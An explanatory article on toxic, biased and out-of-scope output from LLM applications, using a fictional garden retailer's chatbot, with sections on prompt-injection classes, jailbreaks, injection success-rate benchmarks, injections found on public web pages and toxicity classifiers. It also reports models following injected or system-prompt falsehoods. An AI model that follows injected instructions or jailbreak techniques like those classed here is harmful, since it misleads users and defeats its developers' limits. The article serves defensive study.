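# Undesirable output from LLM applications: toxicity, bias, and breaches of application scope or provider terms

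## What an LLM application is and who sets its limits

An LLM application is software that uses a large language model (LLM) to produce its replies. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer or continue the text it receives. Examples of LLM applications include support chatbots, writing and coding aids, and tools that search a firm's documents. Few of the companies that run these products trained the model themselves. Most pay another company for access to one and add their own instructions, data and user interface.

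A firm that does this shows the public text that nobody at the firm wrote or read beforehand, and some of it will be unwelcome. A reply can be toxic, meaning that it insults, threatens, demeans or incites hatred against a person or group. It can be biased, meaning that it is unfair to some group or favours a product, person or view for reasons the reader cannot see. Even a polite reply can be unrelated to the product's purpose or break the model supplier's terms of use.

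### The parties

The model provider trains or serves the language model and sets the terms for its use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The application developer, which some providers call the operator, builds and runs the product. The user types the messages. An output can also affect people who may never open the application, either because it describes them or because it reaches them after the user has copied it, posted it or acted on it.

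A fictional garden retailer has a support assistant on its website that answers questions about products, orders and returns, and handles 100,000 conversations a month. The retailer is the developer, the company it rents the model from is the provider, and the retailer's customers are the users. If the assistant tells a customer that a named rival nursery sells diseased plants, the claim harms the nursery, which took no part in the conversation.

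Provider and developer both set limits on the assistant, at different layers. In *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) distinguish a raw model, which produces whatever it is asked for within the limits of its training data, from the interface around it, which contains the filters. That description fit 2023, but providers now also train the model itself to refuse requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the layers separately (a system card is the report of tests that a provider publishes with a model). In tests with simulated political influence campaigns, a variant with reduced safety training scored close to the maximum, while the fully trained versions refused the tasks. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stricter filters around Fable and looser ones around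 Mythos. On Anthropic's own chat site, the model handled harmful requests better still when safety instructions were added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

So a developer inherits some limits and sets others. The garden retailer cannot retrain the model, but it writes the system prompt and decides what the model may read and what actions its replies can trigger.

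### How a request becomes a reply

When a customer asks a retailer's assistant whether a hedge trimmer can cut thick laurel, and whether it can be returned if it can't, the retailer's software combines the system prompt, which sets out the assistant's job, tone and limits, with the conversation so far and the new message. It then fetches the product page, a few customer reviews, the returns policy and perhaps the order record. The software sends all of this to the provider, whose own filters may screen it, and the model generates a reply. Before the customer sees the reply, the retailer's software processes it and may run another filter, check the format, add a link or open a return. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler version, in which the developer writes a preset prompt with a gap for the user's input and the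 model answers the combined text.

The model receives one long sequence of text. Markers show which parts came from the developer, the user or a fetched document, but the model processes the markers the same way it processes the rest of the text. It has no separate channel for instructions. If a product review contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model receives it along with the retailer's real instructions and may follow it.

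Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname, and the database executes it. Rossi and colleagues point out that programmers have known ways to connect to a database without that risk, and call for equivalents for language models. No equally reliable protection exists yet inside the model itself. Providers rely largely on training the model to put system instructions above the user's, and the user's above any in third-party content. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out this order. The model learns it only as a tendency, so it sometimes gets the order wrong. After many failed attempts on ten commercial applications, Liu and colleagues concluded that an injection depends on the model treating the inserted text as a question to answer when the application meant it as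 data to analyse.

### Direct and indirect injection

A prompt injection is text that makes the model follow instructions its developer did not intend it to follow. In a direct injection, the user types that text, as when a customer manoeuvres the garden assistant into writing a political speech. In an indirect injection, the text is in material that the application reads, such as a web page, an email, a document or a user profile. A supplier might hide a line in a product description so that the assistant praises its fertiliser to customers, who did nothing wrong and have little chance of noticing. In an example from Anthropic, a single email with hidden text, sent to a thousand inboxes, can compromise every AI agent that summarises it.

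In an early attempt to classify these attacks, Rossi and colleagues sorted seventeen variations into ten classes. They searched preprints, forums and social media between May and September 2023, and tested the direct attacks on ChatGPT and GPT-3 where they could.

| Branch | Class | What the attacker does, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Double character | Asks for two voices, one of them supposedly free of the rules |
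| Direct | Virtualisation | Sets up a fictional mode or scenario in which the rules supposedly lapse |
| Direct | Obfuscation | Disguises the forbidden content |
| Direct | Payload splitting | Spreads a request over parts that look harmless separately |
| Direct | Adversarial suffix | Adds a computer-generated string that means nothing to a human reader |
| Direct | Instruction manipulation | Tries to expose or cancel the developer's instructions |
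| Indirect | Active | Sends the text to the application, for example by email |
| Indirect | Passive | Leaves the text in a public place that the application may read |
| Indirect | User-driven | Persuades an unsuspecting user to paste the text in |
| Indirect | Virtual | Tampers with the examples used to train the model |

The list still works as a checklist, but two of its indirect classes don't fit well under that heading. A user-driven injection arrives through the chat box, as a direct one does, but the person typing it is a victim. A virtual injection leaves no trace in the request, so the garden retailer could read all its logs without finding it.

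Rossi and colleagues also thought that many direct injections posed no immediate threat to a developer who builds on another company's model, as long as the output does not go automatically into a database or onto a public page. That seems to understate the risk for a retailer whose customers can post screenshots. Their other advice, to keep sensitive information out of the system prompt because a user may extract it, is sounder.

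### Injection and jailbreaking

Jailbreaking gets a model to produce something its provider trained it to refuse, whereas prompt injection overrides the developer's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on applications built on top of language models, so it requires a developer's instructions to override. A user can still try to jailbreak a model that has none.

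Rossi and colleagues observed that "jailbreak" had become almost a synonym for "prompt injection" in online forums. Five of their six classes of direct injection are attempts to get past content restrictions, which makes them jailbreaks in the stricter sense. Providers tend to test jailbreaks and prompt injection separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on each.

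A customer who tricks the garden assistant into writing a school essay has carried out a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the provider allows essays. Someone who persuades a general-purpose chatbot to write malware has jailbroken it without overriding any retailer's instructions. A customer who gets racist jokes out of the garden assistant has done both, because the retailer's instructions and the provider's training have both failed. Which one failed matters because the retailer can rewrite its prompt, narrow what the assistant reads or add a filter, but only the provider can change how its model was trained.

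### Bad output without an attacker

A lot of unwanted output occurs without anyone trying to trick the application. For example, a customer with too many courgettes might ask the garden assistant for a recipe in good faith, and the assistant might provide one.

Some undesirable output originates in training. Rossi and colleagues describe training text that still carries the racism and sexism of its sources after cleaning. They say stereotyped associations, such as traditional roles for men and women, are a common result. Plain error is another cause. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when neither had reference material, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1 also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

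The developer can also cause undesirable output. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt's instruction to repeat a falsehood if the falsehood seems fairly harmless. If the garden retailer's prompt instructs the assistant to call the house-brand compost the best on the market, customers get biased output from an application that is working as designed, and searching the logs for attacks won't reveal the problem.

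### Three sets of rules

An output can violate law or social norms, the provider's usage policy, or the application scope set by the developer. Law and social norms apply no matter who built the application. Defaming someone or abusing a customer would violate them, though rudeness is seldom illegal. The usage policy is the part of the provider's terms that lists prohibited uses and outputs of its model. Anthropic's policy, for instance, prohibits software for monitoring people without their consent. The application scope is the set of tasks and topics that the developer built the product to handle, and it is usually by far the narrowest of the three.

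The courgette recipe breaks only the retailer's scope. The false claim about the rival nursery may break the law and also falls outside any sensible scope. Monitoring software would breach the provider's policy even in an application made for writing code. A developer can forbid more than its provider does, but it cannot allow what the provider forbids. Scope also varies between products, while the other rules mostly stay the same. A violent scene may be appropriate output from a tool for horror writers but would be out of scope for the garden retailer's assistant.

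### How often injections succeed

According to Rossi and colleagues, the company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and a public demonstration by Riley Goodside spread widely that September. In early 2023, a user got Microsoft's new Bing Chat to reveal its internal name and rules. Later that year, Liu and colleagues found that 31 of 36 commercial applications were susceptible to an attack method they had developed. In their pilot study, simpler attacks had partially succeeded on only two of ten applications, partly because some products treated input as data or enforced a fixed format.

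Anthropic's system card of September 2026 gives the most detailed current figures on indirect injections. The security firm Gray Swan ran the tests on a benchmark it had created with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and model developers. Gray Swan selected 1,804 indirect injections that had worked across several models in public competitions, and placed them in 37 scenarios in which a model writes code, uses tools or operates a computer screen. The attacks try to cause serious damage, such as leaking private data or moving money. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the rate is 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company; most of the others are between 24% and 53%.

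These numbers depend heavily on the test. At launch, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% at fifteen attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, and no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The later figure of 4.8% comes from a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the rise. The setting also matters. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200.

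Attackers who adjust to their target do better than any fixed list of attacks. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker, which Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models, 200 times on each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts and broke 31 scenarios at least once. Detectors that inspect incoming material cut this to 2.05% and 18 scenarios. Against the older Claude Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded in only 0.3% of attempts and broke 7 scenarios even without detectors, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites researchers who had already complained that the June card played down Mythos 5's weaker resistance to injection. Anthropic describes its adaptive test as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers rarely know the deployment, and they risk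 detection with every attempt.

According to OpenAI figures reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol resists 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so roughly one indirect injection in 35 gets through. *FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the finding.

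NTBench, which Gong and colleagues published in October 2026, is the more telling test for an assistant that mostly writes text. They suspected that models resist injections that plainly abandon the user's task but accept those that ask for a normal-looking answer with something wrong in it. In their example, notes for a workshop announcement contain an injected instruction to move the starting time by an hour. They tested seven models on tasks such as summarising a document or answering questions from it, with three injections per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which at least one of the three worked.

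| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 |

Meta-SecAlign-70B was trained specifically to resist injection, but it ranks no higher than the middle of the models tested on incorrect answers. The rates may be somewhat higher than a well-defended product would show, because the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it low where they could, and because human reviewers agreed that an "incorrect" target was incorrect in only 91.3% of the cases they checked. The rates could also be too low, because the researchers didn't adapt the injections to particular models, as a determined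 attacker would.

The garden retailer's forecast varies greatly with the choice of test. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand brings in a document containing an injection, or 100 a month. About one injection would succeed every ten months at Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, and about three a month at OpenAI's indirect rate for GPT-6 Sol. If the injections were designed only to make a small false change to an ordinary answer, such as a wrong returns deadline, about sixteen a month would succeed at GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 15.9% on NTBench.

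## Sorting an unwanted output by who it harms

A forecast of this kind counts every successful injection once, whatever its effect. But a wrong returns deadline can cost a customer the price of a mower, a racist joke demeans people who may never visit the site, and generating a school essay costs the retailer a fraction of a penny. Before choosing a test or a filter, the retailer needs to know who an output harms. An output can harm society (readers, people it describes and the wider public), the application developer, or the model provider.

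### Five questions about one output

The order matters, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Who saw it? Perhaps only the person typing, perhaps another customer or the public. If the output went to another program, such as the one that opens returns, look at what that program did with it.
2. Who is it about? It could describe the reader, a named person or firm (such as the rival nursery), a whole group, or nobody.
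3. Did the reader ask for it? Check the fetched documents as well as the chat, in case of an indirect injection.
4. Which rule did it break? It could be a law or social norm, the provider's usage policy, the application scope, or several of these at once.
5. Who bears the cost? List everyone who loses money, time, standing or fair treatment, including those who lose only a little.

Suppose a user gets the garden assistant to write two hundred posts backing a council candidate over the candidate's opponents, then publishes them under invented names. The user asked for the posts and saw them first, and voters saw them later without having asked for them. The posts fall outside the retailer's scope, breach the usage policy if the provider restricts campaigning, as some do, and may break election law. They harm voters, who mistake one person's work for the opinion of two hundred people. They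 also harm the retailer, which pays for the text and appears to back a candidate if the source becomes known, and the provider, whose model has been used in an influence campaign.

The table adds four more outputs. The slur appears in an answer about lawnmowers because someone planted an instruction in a product review. The hidden preference comes from a supplier's product description and makes the assistant recommend that supplier's fertiliser over cheaper equivalents. The other two outputs involve no attacker. A user asked for the Python script, which renames holiday photos. In the refund promise, the assistant tells a customer that she can return opened compost within ninety days, when the retailer accepts only unopened bags within thirty.

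| Output | Society | Developer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur | Insults the reader and demeans a group | Loses customers, and more if a screenshot spreads | Its model has produced hate speech |
| Hidden brand preference | Customers overpay and rival suppliers lose sales | Loses trust, and perhaps margin | Little |
| Working Python script | None | Pays for text it has no use for | None |
| Campaign material | Misleads voters about who is speaking | Appears to take sides, and may lose its access to the model | Possible breach of its usage policy |
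| Invented refund promise | The customer relies on it and may lose money | Pays the refund or has a dispute | Little |

Who each output harms depends on the details. A script that collected people's home addresses would also harm society. If the retailer had written the brand preference into its own system prompt, the retailer would be the cause of the harm and no longer a victim.

### How the harms differ

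An unwanted output can cost many people a little or one person a lot. Suppose 2,000 of the assistant's 100,000 monthly conversations end in a fertiliser recommendation, and the hidden preference makes each of those customers spend £3 too much. Together they lose £6,000 a month, but hardly anyone would complain about £3, even after finding out. The refund promise affects one customer and involves perhaps £60, but the retailer will hear about it as soon as its staff refuse to pay.

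Anyone who reads a slur notices it, but a biased recommendation looks like ordinary advice, so the customer doesn't know to report it. The retailer running the assistant can find the bias more easily, by comparing how often the assistant recommends each brand before and after a product description changes. It can find out-of-scope output, such as a Python script, by reading its logs. The provider handles traffic from many developers, so it may recognise a political campaign that each developer sees only as a few odd conversations.

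The person harmed may also be the one least likely to notice. In another version of the workshop example from Gong and colleagues, the injection adds the organiser's private phone number to the announcement and leaves the rest accurate, so readers can still use the announcement while the organiser receives the calls. Injections of this kind succeed more often than obvious ones, so the outputs that readers are least likely to report are among the easier ones to cause.

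Financial loss is the easiest harm to reverse. The retailer can honour the refund promise, whether or not the law requires it, and leave the customer no worse off. An apology for a slur repairs less, and a correction to campaign material is useless after polling day. Harm to the provider builds up slowly, because a slur from one shop's application barely affects it, but the same failure across thousands of applications would matter. The provider can also respond by cutting off the developer, which harms the retailer.

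### The same insult, two readers

A prankster spends ten minutes getting the assistant to swear at him and call him a useless gardener. Only he sees the reply, it is about him, and he asked for it. The reply breaks the retailer's rules, but the only harm so far is the money spent on running the conversation.

A week later, a customer asks when to prune her roses. The assistant fetches a gardening page, follows an instruction someone planted there, and insults her in the same words. She didn't ask for that, and she has no reason to think anyone but the retailer is responsible. The planted text is also still there for the next customer who asks about roses. The retailer can block the prankster's account, but here it has to find the page and stop the assistant from reading it. A filter that checks only the reply would treat the two insults the same way.

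The prankster's insult does more harm if he posts a screenshot, especially one that leaves out the ten minutes of coaxing. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, cites the parcel company DPD, whose chatbot gave offensive and sarcastic replies to unexpected prompts, as an example of how a firm can face public backlash. If the insult targets an ethnic group, posting it also exposes it to people who never asked for it. When a chatbot replies in public, as xAI's Grok does on X, its insults are public from the start.

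### What other classifications miss

In *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models*, Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024) sort attacks by whether they target the user, the model or a third party, and then by the security property they compromise. That property can be confidentiality (keeping information from the wrong people), integrity (keeping it accurate and complete) or availability (keeping the service usable). This makes it easy to fit attacks on language models into a firm's existing security work.

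The garden retailer's outputs fit this scheme less well. Derner and colleagues wanted categories that don't overlap, but they class prompt injection as an attack on the model and offensive content as an attack on a third party, and the planted slur is both. In their scheme, attacks on the user depend on unauthorised access to the channel between user and model, for example to eavesdrop or to alter a prompt in transit. A person who plants text in a product review needs no such access, but the customer who reads the slur is still a user who has been harmed. The developer isn't a separate target, so the scheme has no separate category for the retailer's losses. The refund promise doesn't fit any category either, because it didn't result from an attack.

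Derner and colleagues do describe attacks that combine steps, which the five questions don't cover. For example, an attacker can first get a model to reveal information about key people at a company and then have it write a phishing email to one of them. Someone who judges each output separately could approve both.

General harm taxonomies sort by content. Microsoft uses a list of eleven categories for its AI products, including hate speech, inappropriate language, fairness and election integrity. The slur fits easily, but the other four outputs don't:

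- The fairness category covers worse treatment of people because of demographic characteristics, which leaves out favouritism towards a brand of fertiliser.
- The election category requires content that misrepresents or fabricates information with the intent of misleading others, so accurate praise of a candidate under invented names may escape it.
- The category for false information also requires an intent to deceive or manipulate the public, and an assistant that gets a returns policy wrong has no such intent.
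- A harmless Python script belongs nowhere, because a list written for many products can't include the scope of one shop.

Microsoft does consider context when it decides whether to investigate a report, including how the user interacted with the system and whether the information was already available. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) makes context central and proposes evaluating a system at three layers. For misinformation, evaluators would ask how often the system produces false statements, then whether those statements mislead the people who use it, and then whether they damage public knowledge or trust in shared media. The second and third layers cover effects on users and society, which a list of content types leaves out. But none of the layers separates a loss to the retailer from a loss to its provider, and a developer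 needs that distinction to decide whom to call.

Security companies also rank injections by the attacker's intent. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, rates forcing irrelevant output as low severity, forcing positive reviews as medium, and extracting the system prompt as critical. Unit 42 ranks extraction so high because an attacker can use the prompt to plan better attacks. Microsoft doesn't count extraction as a vulnerability, and extraction by itself takes nothing from another user.

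### Is elicited content only an embarrassment?

One could object that most of this sorting doesn't matter. If someone deliberately gets a chatbot to give a rude reply, the company is embarrassed but its security is intact. The largest companies mostly take this view in their bug-bounty rules, which set out what they pay outsiders to find.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for a qualifying flaw. It doesn't normally reward reports of content-related issues, or of prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. An injection that steals another user's data or acts on that user's behalf is rated "critical" if the victim doesn't have to click on anything, and "important", one level lower, if the victim does have to click. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of content issues and only decides whether they are in scope for investigation.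 Andrew Paverd had already said on Microsoft's threat intelligence podcast that the company would immediately address an injection that could harm other users, while one that merely made the AI behave a little differently might not qualify for a bounty (Microsoft, 2024).

Google started a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported that the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, which Google treats as content issues but still encourages people to report. It pays for attacks with certain consequences, such as stealing data or persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment. OpenAI opened a safety bounty in March 2026 that excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward a flaw that creates a direct path to user harm if it has a discrete fix.

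The demand for a discrete fix dates back to at least 2023, when TechTarget quoted OpenAI's rules as saying that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is a good reason not to pay for each issue separately, but it doesn't affect how much harm the issues do. Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content through the same portal as security flaws, under the label "AI derived harm".

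The rules also support part of the case for sorting by victim. Microsoft asks whether anyone other than the attacker is harmed, which largely separates the prankster from the customer with the roses. Companies do pay for elicited content when the possible harm to society is grave enough. OpenAI (2026) offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards, even though the person who receives the dangerous answer asked for it.

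Bounty rules would still be a poor guide for the retailer. The insult to the customer with the roses would probably earn nothing from Microsoft, because it is a content problem and steals no data, yet it is one of the worst things the assistant could do to her. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found a similar gap across the industry. They read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, only 48 of which explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Of the policies that addressed each problem, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, 45% harmful output, 27% jailbreaking and 17% hallucination. But they also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving such vendors, and most of the incidents concerned content safety. Their sample leaves out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, so it doesn't show how firms like the garden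 retailer handle such reports.

So the objection holds for little beyond the prankster's private insult. Even that insult is worth investigating, because it shows that a user can override the retailer's instructions. If the assistant can also open returns or issue vouchers, the retailer should check whether the same weakness affects those actions.

### What injections on public web pages aim at

The example of the customer with the roses matters less if nobody plants such text. Three groups searched for it in 2026, and Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, added results from two search engines that index internet-connected servers, and checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. This left 15,387 injections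 on 11,722 pages. In the crawl alone, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

The table gives the aims they identified. An injection can have more than one aim, so the figures add up to more than the total. The last column shows who would be harmed if the injection worked on an assistant like the garden retailer's.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
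| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Mostly the developer |
| Protect the site's data from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 | Developer, which loses a source |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Mostly the developer |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Depends on the new task |
| Manipulate a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Readers and competitors |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Users and the developer |

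Most of the disruption consists of requests for useless output, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Much of the rest comes from site owners who don't want AI systems to copy their pages. Reputation manipulation is the aim closest to the hidden fertiliser preference, and it includes 1,040 attempts to promote content or products and 502 to force positive reviews. A few sites can inflate such figures. For example, the 542 attempts to make a model cite a particular source came from two hosts.

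The search probably missed the subtlest injections. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task outright, but they had searched largely for phrases used to do that. A product description containing an instruction to prefer one brand, worded without a stock phrase, would not have matched. The injections they found were weak. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

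Among the detections in Unit 42's telemetry, irrelevant output was again the most common aim, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data at 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5%. By contrast, attempts to make a system run commands, many of them destructive, made up only about 1% of injections in the count by Khodayari and colleagues. The difference may be because a security company's telemetry is likely to contain more malicious sites than a general crawl. One page in Unit 42's collection told AI systems to write only praise for a spa in Costa Rica. Another, a scam advertisement for "military glasses", contained 24 attempts to make an automated ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an ad reviewer in real use.

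Google searched several monthly versions of the same public crawl and published its findings in April 2026. It found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a small number of attempts to steal or destroy data, most of them crude. The number of malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The crawl excludes most social media, and none of the three searches covered the private product feeds that suppliers send to a shop.

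All three sources include self-promotion as an aim. None lists insulting the reader as a separate aim, though some of Google's pranks change an assistant's tone. If a retailer's assistant reads suppliers' descriptions, text planted in them is therefore more likely to produce a hidden preference than a slur, and customers are much less likely to report the preference.

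## Testing for toxic output

To measure toxicity, a tester sends the application a set of messages and calculates the share of replies that are toxic. The result depends heavily on what the tester counts as toxic, who or what grades the replies, and where the messages come from.

### Defining toxicity

A test for toxic output needs a written definition of toxicity precise enough to settle borderline cases. For example, if a customer asks the garden assistant to judge his planting plan and it calls the plan idiotic, one grader will see an insult and another blunt advice.

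The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free text-scoring service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw defines a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, criticises this definition. It cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there, so toxic comments don't reliably drive readers away. The annotators who labelled Perspective's training examples also followed a looser rule than the public definition, because they could mark a comment as toxic if it met only one of the two conditions.

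Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for a characteristic such as race or religion. Hartmann and colleagues found that some researchers set out to study hate speech but measured toxicity, without mentioning the difference. A retailer should count the two separately, because a rude reply may lose a customer but hate speech can also break the law.

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo et al., 2025) describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency tests its own chatbots. It recommends fitting the definition of toxicity to the product, dividing hateful content by severity, and borrowing the wording of national anti-discrimination law where possible. The garden retailer might use three levels: rudeness, insults or threats aimed at a person, and attacks on a group. Each level needs examples, and so does acceptable text that looks bad out of context, such as mentions of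 killing slugs, poisoning weeds or buying hoes.

### Why annotators disagree

Even with a good definition, annotators often disagree because the meaning of a sentence depends on who says it to whom. A slur that a group has reclaimed can be friendly between members and hateful from an outsider. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that annotators' backgrounds, beliefs and instructions affect how they label borderline cases.

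A majority vote hides disagreement among annotators. If two of five find a reply offensive, the vote labels it harmless, although many customers may react as those two did. Hartmann and colleagues would keep the disagreement and have the score show how much the annotators agree.

Annotators agree much more on blatant material. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, had two annotators label 600 model responses to prompts that contained overtly harmful text. Their agreement was 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A garden retailer's hardest cases will instead be sarcastic remarks and bad jokes, so it should have at least three people with different backgrounds label a few hundred replies, and record the split votes.

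### Turning a score into a yes or no

Testers can't read every reply, so they use a classifier, a model that scores each reply for toxicity, and choose a cut-off above which a reply counts as toxic. Suppose that four of the garden assistant's 300 test replies score 0.55, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.93, and the rest score below 0.3. The failure rate for these same replies is 1.3% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.3% with a cut-off of 0.9.

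Jigsaw scaled Perspective scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a mix unlike a shop's replies. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of readers would object, or that the text is 70% as bad as it could be. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers often picked a cut-off such as 0.7 without reporting it. Before the test, a tester should set the cut-off that best matches human labels on replies from the application itself. A live filter may need a different cut-off, because wrongly blocking a reply leaves a customer without an answer.

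The classifier can also change between tests. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test texts, with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The number of toxic texts fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a well-known benchmark. A retailer that tested in March and again in September could mistake such a change for an improvement in its assistant. To avoid this, it can keep the old replies and grade them with the same version of the classifier as the new ones.

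### Common classifier errors

Perspective's score doesn't take into account who wrote a text, to whom, or in reply to what. If a customer complains that a neighbour shouted a slur at her, and the assistant repeats the word while condemning it, Perspective may flag the assistant's reply. Hartmann and colleagues list studies in which Perspective labelled replies to hate speech as hateful and flagged reclaimed slurs and African-American English too often. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

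Perspective also misses a lot of toxic content. Hateful text that depends on background knowledge tends to get through because it contains no offensive words. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective reads only the first 501 characters, so a long pruning guide that ended with an insult would pass.

False alarms make the assistant look worse than it is and waste the time of the staff who check them. Misses make it look better than it is, and they are more dangerous because a tester who sees no flags has no reason to look further.

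Jigsaw disclosed many of Perspective's weaknesses itself, while its closed competitors have disclosed much less about theirs. Hartmann and colleagues concede that the long list of known errors doesn't show that Perspective was worse than the competing tools.

### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, and that it won't directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw's explanation is that AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. In a thread on the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, Perspective users are advised to switch to a general language model.

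Perspective has no exact replacement. Detoxify is free and open, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and its makers warn that it classifies swearing as toxic whatever the intent. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but its thirteen categories are fixed, and OpenAI can change the model without changing its name. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guardrail classifiers that anyone can download and use with their own written policy. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier offers both reproducible results and a clear account of what it measures.

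Chu and colleagues compared several of these tools with the human labels on their 600 responses. Perspective and the first Llama Guard were right less than 73% of the time. Llama Guard 2 and 3 were right about 80% of the time, similar to OpenAI's service. The study followed OpenAI's policies, which probably helped OpenAI's tool. The sample was also full of harmful text, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate the tools are on harmless text.

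A downloadable classifier looks like the best choice for the garden retailer, which can keep one version for as long as it likes and state in the classifier's policy that killing slugs is acceptable. The retailer should save the policy's wording with the results, because a change in wording can alter the scores as much as a new model would.

### A shopping assistant in 2023

An early study, *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023), tested an application much like the garden retailer's. Jiang, Xu and colleagues built a shopping chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and gave it a database of stock and promotions. They wrote 50 queries, most of them ordinary shopping questions, such as a request to compare two fruits. Then they tampered with the database, as an outsider might, or with the system prompt, as a dishonest developer could.

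They also used 100 prompts to test for bias, which they defined as a preference for one product over another. In those tests, the dishonest developer altered the customer's query, the system prompt, or the model's answer on its way back to the customer. The table gives the share of replies that human graders judged toxic or biased.

| Test | What the attacker changed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
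| Toxicity | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Toxicity | Database, with openly toxic text | 78% | 88% |
| Toxicity | Database, with less obvious toxic text | 84% | 100% |
| Toxicity | System prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Bias | Nothing | 2% | 0% |
| Bias | Customer's query | 62% | 99% |
| Bias | System prompt | 97% | 100% |
| Bias | Model's answer | 83% | 80% |

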